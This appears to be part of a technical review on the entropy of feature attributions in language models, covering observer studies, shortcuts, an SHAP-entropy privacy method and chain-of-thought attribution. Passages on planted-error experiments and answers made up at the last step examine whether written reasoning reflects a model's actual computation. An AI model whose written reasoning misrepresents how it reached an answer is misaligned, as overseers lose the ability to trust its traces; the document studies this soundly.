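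| Explanation shown to the observer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence plus top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The shortest explanation didn't help, and longer ones generally did better. Showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. These results are some evidence against the idea that focused explanations are easier to use, at least when they focus on a single word without its context.

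However, the gains may not come from learning what the model relied on. The observer could already read the whole passage. Adding the top word to the top sentence gave the observer more information but lowered the gain, and rewriting the evidence in fluent English removed most of the gain. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so some of the benefit of such reasoning was general help with the passage.

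Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the original ones, with and without explanations. The attributions that had helped GPT-5-mini most were not reliably the ones that helped the small models. Sun measures usefulness in a similar way, as the accuracy of an imitator trained with explanations minus that of one trained without them. Each imitator gets the same number of unique tokens from every type of explanation, so longer explanations have no advantage from length alone.

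The results were worse when the observer had to recognise a model's writing. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) asked a small language model to pick out one model's summary of a news article from five candidates. It was right 6.2% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance, because it chose the summary by Llama 3 in more than 80% of cases. Showing it the most influential sentences made little difference, and showing it phrases lowered its accuracy to between 4.2% and 4.5%. Urban found the influential text with LIME, a method related to SHAP that fits a simple model to the effects of removing text.

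We can't learn much about the quality of the explanations from an observer this biased. But Urban identifies a problem that would also affect a better observer. The attributions often pointed to the opening sentences of an article, which all the summaries drew on. Attributions could accurately show what a model used and still not distinguish it from the other models, which differed mainly in style.

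It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. Hong and Roth do not settle how closely a language model's predictions match human ones. The studies that asked people, such as Boyle and colleagues' test of user-chosen units, mostly measured which explanations participants preferred or found useful.

### When focus is a warning sign

A focused attribution can also come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. For example, a classifier that relies on the giveaway words planted in the Yelp reviews could have the same attribution entropy as one that relies on a sensible word.

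Comparing the attribution with human-marked words catches a shortcut only if the annotators would reject the word it relies on. In one of Joshi and colleagues' hate speech examples, "refugees" ranks first in the reference, which is reasonable because the post attacks refugees. But SHAP would also give that word most of the attribution for a classifier that flagged every post mentioning refugees. The explanation would be focused, faithful and in agreement with the reference, even though the classifier's rule was bad. Testing the classifier on a harmless sentence about refugees would expose the problem.

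Joshi and colleagues' fake news data has a similar weakness. They note that keywords such as politicians' names often determine whether a post counts as fake. For a joke headline about the Kardashians having "nothing left to reveal", GPT-4.1 ranked "kardashians" first. A person would more likely say that the headline is absurd, a judgment that depends on the whole sentence. In the GenderBias test, a high score for "woman" indicates bias rather than good reasoning.

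Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, go further and treat low entropy as a sign of memorisation. Their models forecast a household's electricity use from the consumption of appliances such as kettles and fridges. They assume that memorised training examples have SHAP values concentrated on a few inputs, which an attacker could use to work out whose data trained the model. To prevent this, they add a penalty during training that pushes entropy $H$ towards a chosen target $\alpha$:

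$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda(\alpha-H)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They don't compare the entropy of memorised and unseen examples, which would test the assumption, and their results give some reason to doubt it. They also trained a model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single example can affect the result. This model should therefore memorise the least, but it had the lowest entropy in all three houses.

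| House | Ordinary model | Model with entropy penalty | Model with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 6.03 | 5.27 |
| 2 | 5.34 | 6.22 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 6.58 | 6.60 | 5.57 |

Sharma and colleagues take their own model's higher entropy as evidence of better privacy. More even attributions may well reveal less about which appliances a household uses. But the penalty acts directly on entropy, so a higher value doesn't show that the model has memorised less. Testing that would require comparing attributions for training examples with those for similar examples the model has never seen.

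## What does the spread of attributions say about chain-of-thought reasoning?

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so researchers can score how much a step depends on each part of the preceding text and compute the entropy of those scores. An early result suggests that better reasoners have higher entropy, the opposite of what we would expect if focused attributions indicated clear reasoning.

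### A 2023 experiment on arithmetic

Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, computed Shapley values for the numbers in a short piece of arithmetic reasoning. For each number, the payoff was its log probability given the text before it, and the earlier numbers shared the credit. Gao removed a number by replacing it with underscores. Gao then set the few negative scores to zero, scaled the rest to sum to one, and reported the entropy averaged over all the numbers. Setting scores to zero can itself change the entropy.

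Language models process text from left to right, so one call on a text with some blanks gives the log probability of every number in it. Scoring $n$ numbers therefore takes $2^n$ calls in total, not $2^n$ for each number. The number of calls still doubles with every extra unit, which is why Gao left out the words.

| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Effective number of units |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
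| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

Entropy rose with capability across the three models, so if low entropy meant clear reasoning, the weakest model would have reasoned most clearly. But the figures come from one example sentence, and Gao describes the analysis as less rigorous than intended.

The trend could also come from the models' confidence. In the earlier example, two units added 4 and 1 to the log-odds, and the effective number was 1.82 with log probability as the payoff. If a more confident model doubled both effects, their ratio would stay the same, but the shares would even out to 59% and 41% and the effective number would rise to 1.97. GPT-4 was probably more confident about the arithmetic than the older models, so some increase in entropy would be unsurprising.

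Commenters on the post raised two other objections. One was that many numbers in a chain of thought are copies of earlier ones. The 9 in "3 + 6 = 9" seemed to depend more on the first 3 in the text than on the 3 in the sum. Copies of a number can share its attribution, so mean entropy partly measures repetition. The commenter suggested looking only at the results of calculations. Repetition alone can't explain the trend, since the example sentence repeats the same numbers for every model, but the better models may use more of the copies.

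The other objection, that Shapley values let a coalition form in any order while order matters in language, is mostly a misunderstanding. Parts of the text join the coalition in different orders, but they keep their positions in the text. A real, related problem is that Shapley values ignore that a copy exists because of the original, and give the two equal credit if either alone is enough to produce the output.

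### Planted errors

Gao also tested whether later steps use earlier ones. The models solved school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each solution that reached the right answer, Gao changed one randomly chosen number by up to 3 in either direction, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A model that strictly followed its written steps would nearly always carry the error through to the answer.

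| Model and prompt | Accuracy before the change | Error not carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked examples | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4 base model, two worked examples | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, no worked examples | 43% | 33% |

The second percentage counts only problems that the model originally solved. With 100 problems per setting, it corresponds to about 60 of 88 problems for GPT-4 and 14 of 43 for GPT-3.5. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

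It has at least three possible interpretations. The first is that the model may treat the wrong number as a typo. Someone who reads "23 − 20 = 5" might silently correct it, and the written steps would still be a fair account of the reasoning. A commenter added that models should correct errors more readily when correction takes little effort, and a miscopied number takes almost none to fix.

Another possible explanation is that the model relies on redundant evidence. The correct number often still appears in the question or in an earlier step, and these correct copies can outweigh the altered one. The entropy result fits this explanation, because GPT-4 seemed to draw on more sources for each number.

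The more worrying interpretation is that the model does much of the calculation internally without writing it down. Gao ruled out the simplest version of this by looking at problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer immediately. GPT-4 still recovered from the planted error 65% of the time on these problems. It needed some written steps to solve them, but it could still have redone the altered step internally.

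Changing every copy of a number, including the one in the question, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model was correcting a typo or relying on redundant copies, a consistent change should alter the answer. A commenter proposed a similar test that replaces a number and all its later repetitions with a symbol such as "X". The post doesn't include such a test. Gao concludes only that a naively optimistic view of chain of thought is wrong, and doesn't present strong evidence of a deeper problem.

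High entropy is consistent with all three readings. If the redundancy reading is correct, a diffuse attribution is a sign of robustness, because no single wrong number can make the answer wrong.

### Entropy across a whole reasoning trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured entropy on a much larger scale. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt into sentences or lines and the model's output into paragraphs. For each output unit $t$, it approximates the average log probability of the unit's tokens by a linear model,

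$$v_t(z)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_{j<t}c_{j,t}\,z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the earlier unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $c_{j,t}$ is the score of unit $j$. By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once and records the log probabilities of all later units, so the number of model calls grows only in proportion to the number of units.

These scores are not Shapley values. With $m$ earlier units, the linear model has $m+1$ unknowns, the $m$ scores and $\gamma_t$. It also has $m+1$ distinct observations, one from the complete text and one for each missing earlier unit. (Removing a later unit has no effect on unit $t$.) Wei and colleagues used no penalty on the coefficients in their experiments, so the fit is exact and

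$$c_{j,t}=v_t(\text{all units})-v_t(\text{all units except }j).$$

That is the leave-one-out score. It misses redundant steps, which is why Gao used Shapley values instead. A second version of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, which doubles the number of calls.

To test faithfulness, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of importance and measured how much the log probability of the later unit fell. They compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) that masks one sentence at a time and measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. They also asked models to rank the steps of their own reasoning. The table shows the area under the curve on GSM8K, where higher is better. "DS" marks models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

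| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Sentence masking | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Model ranks its own steps (better of two prompts) | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |

Default AttriCoT beat sentence masking in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, which also covered harder maths, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because both use the fall in log probability after a deletion. When only one unit is removed, the unit with the highest leave-one-out score gives the largest possible fall by definition. This bias is less likely to explain why the models ranked their own steps poorly, which suggests that asking a model which steps mattered is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

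Wei and colleagues then computed normalised entropy for each output unit. DS-Qwen3-8B generally had the most diffuse attributions, followed by Qwen3-8B. These two models also wrote longer chains of thought and had smaller attribution scores than the other two. On GSM8K, the average absolute score was 0.05 for DS-Qwen3-8B and 0.23 for DS-Qwen-14B.

Small scores could account for part of the difference in entropy. Suppose a step has 50 earlier units, and removing any one of 49 of them changes the log probability by 0.01. If removing the remaining unit lowers the log probability by 2, normalised entropy is 0.32. If removing it lowers the log probability by only 0.5, normalised entropy is 0.67. The step depends on one unit in both cases, but the small changes make up more of the total when that unit's effect is weaker.

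Entropy also varied with position in the output. It started high and soon dropped on the two maths datasets and the logic puzzles, but not on the science and general-knowledge questions. In most cases it then rose slowly or stayed level before falling sharply at the end. The last units usually state or summarise the answer, so they may repeat a few earlier lines. If so, the most focused attributions are in the part of the trace that contains the least reasoning.

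Wei and colleagues leave the relation between these patterns and the correctness of the answer to future work.

### How reasoning absorbs the prompt's credit

Researchers who want to know which parts of the prompt mattered may compute entropy over the prompt alone, but a chain of thought makes that entropy hard to interpret. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B find several linked items in a long document, once answering directly and once reasoning first. The model answered correctly both ways. The researchers then traced the final answer back to earlier tokens with AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through the network's layers.

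The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. This is expected because the model can get the answer from its last few steps. But the ranking of the prompt tokens also got worse. When the model answered directly, 26% of the tokens that held the necessary information were among the top-scoring tenth of the prompt. With reasoning, the figure fell below the 10% expected from a random ranking. Entropy computed from such scores measures how unevenly the method spread the remaining credit, but it indicates almost nothing about where the evidence was.

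Shapley values have the same problem in a different form. Suppose a question says that Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and answers 7. If an experimenter removes words from the question but keeps the written reasoning in every coalition, the answer will probably stay at 7 whichever words are removed. All the scores are then close to zero, and the entropy depends on tiny fluctuations. If the model instead writes new reasoning for each coalition, removing the 3 changes the answer, and the question's words receive credit again. However, the calls take longer, and random variation in the reasoning adds noise. Anyone reporting an entropy figure for a reasoning model therefore needs to state which set-up produced it.

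#### Passing the credit back

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, redistributes the credit in rounds. The first round traces the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. The next round takes the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by the credit they have just received, and traces them back in turn. The final scores for the prompt are

$$w=w^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Bigr)w^{(k)},$$

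where $w^{(k)}$ holds the prompt tokens' scores in round $k$ (counting the first round as 0) and $\rho_j$ is the fraction of credit that stayed in the reasoning in round $j$. The experiments use $K=1$, a single extra round.

In an invented example, suppose the first round gives 90% of the credit to the reasoning, 8% to fact A in the prompt and 2% to fact B. Tracing the reasoning back gives 10% of its credit to A, 30% to B and 60% to earlier reasoning. A's final score is 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17%, and B's is 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29%. Within the prompt, A's share drops from 80% to 37%, B becomes the top fact, and the effective number rises from 1.65 to 1.93. With other numbers, passing the credit back could instead make the attribution more focused.

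In this example, 54% of the credit is still in the reasoning after the extra round. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) criticises FlashTrace for following only a limited number of steps and proposes adding up the credit over all paths instead.

FlashTrace's scores measure how much of a token's internal representation passes into those of later tokens, with negative contributions set to zero. They aren't Shapley values either, and Pan and colleagues say they don't measure a direct causal effect. On the hardest of four tasks that required following a chain of variables, FlashTrace placed 51% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17% for the next best method. Its advantage was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 0.348 on a deletion test (lower is better) and the closest competitor scored 0.354.

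Other methods also gain from following the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) connects each generated piece of text to everything before it and adds up the influence along the paths. This improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the scores, and in a retrieval test it found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

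The clearest case of misleading focus comes from multi-turn conversations with AI agents. On one benchmark in *Tokengeist* (2026), ordinary attribution found only 18% of the turns where the information originated, while tracing back through each intermediate turn found 87%. Without this tracing, fewer than a fifth of the relevant turns two steps back scored above zero. The others scored zero because the method stopped too early, and those zeros made the attribution more concentrated.

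### A few decisive steps

Some reasoning seems to depend heavily on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after each sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compared the final answers, excluding continuations that replaced the sentence with a similar one. A few sentences had an outsized effect, usually ones in which the model made a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

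Calculations moved the answer most under a different measure, in which Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That decision sharply raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses the decision's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Both measures can therefore show concentrated importance, but on different steps.

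A long trace can also look focused because much of it is filler. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that only a small part of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer, while most of the text is repetitive or cut short. Low normalised entropy over such a trace may mainly reflect how wordy the model is.

### Attribution spread and correct answers

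If focus were a sign of good reasoning, correct answers should tend to have more focused attributions than incorrect ones. No study seems to have tested this directly with Shapley values and entropy. The closest is *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen et al., 2025), which computed Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in worked examples in the prompt. It counted the expressions with a positive average score and compared this count with the model's accuracy on new problems.

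The count is closer to a measure of spread than of focus, since it rises when more expressions help. It correlated positively with accuracy in 37 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. The average correlation was 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.33 for Llama 3 and 0.31 for Qwen 2.5, and individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82. If anything, these results link higher accuracy to attributions with more contributing units.

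Length may partly explain this result, because longer examples have more expressions that could score above zero. For Llama 2 on GSM8K with one or two worked examples, counting all the expressions predicted accuracy as well as counting only the positive ones. In other settings the total count was usually a worse predictor, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

As printed, the payoff would also score a wrong answer at least as high as a correct one. It multiplies the average log probability of the answer, which is never positive, by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Xin and colleagues presumably used a positive measure of confidence in practice.

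Studies of individual answers have mostly found that simple summaries of spread don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) represents each chain of thought as a graph of steps and the dependencies between them. The number of steps and links, graph density and the number of links per step predicted correctness less well than text length alone. A model trained on the full graphs did better, outperforming an earlier tree-based method by up to 2.5%. The structure of reasoning may therefore carry information about correctness that is lost in a single figure such as density or entropy.

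Another null result comes from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested whether the model gets a logic task wrong because it relies on distracting facts. It compared 286 successes with 69 failures and found that attribution stayed on the relevant facts even when the answer was wrong. Evidently, a model can attend to the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a substantial fraction of failures on MATH likewise remained unexplained after two kinds of attribution analysis.

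Where researchers have found differences, narrow dependence sometimes accompanies errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) examines answers that a model is supposed to base on documents. Content words normally depend partly on distant text, while linking words such as "the" depend mostly on the same sentence. Made-up content had attributions that looked like those of linking words. The evidence is a set of example heat maps, so it is suggestive at best.

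*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the importance of each reasoning step by sampling 50 continuations from it. In incorrect responses by a model without extended reasoning, the step that most often mattered was the one that stated the final answer. The model seemed to make up the answer at the last moment instead of deriving it from the earlier steps. An attribution over those steps could be very focused, but the focus would reflect a lack of reasoning.

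Evidence from attention is mixed. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) measured the entropy of attention weights, which show how a model distributes attention across tokens but not how much each token contributes to the output. Average entropy often failed to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. However, entropy fell more clearly towards the end of correct answers, and on some datasets it fluctuated more during incorrect ones. The timing of changes in entropy may therefore be more informative than its average.

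The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities does track correctness. *REWIND* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses to the same maths problems, and average entropy was higher for the incorrect ones on 88% of the problems that had both. But this entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and it can't be used to measure the spread of an attribution. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compared next-token entropy with attention entropy and found every combination of high and low, including tokens that were easy to predict even though the model's attention was spread widely over the earlier text.
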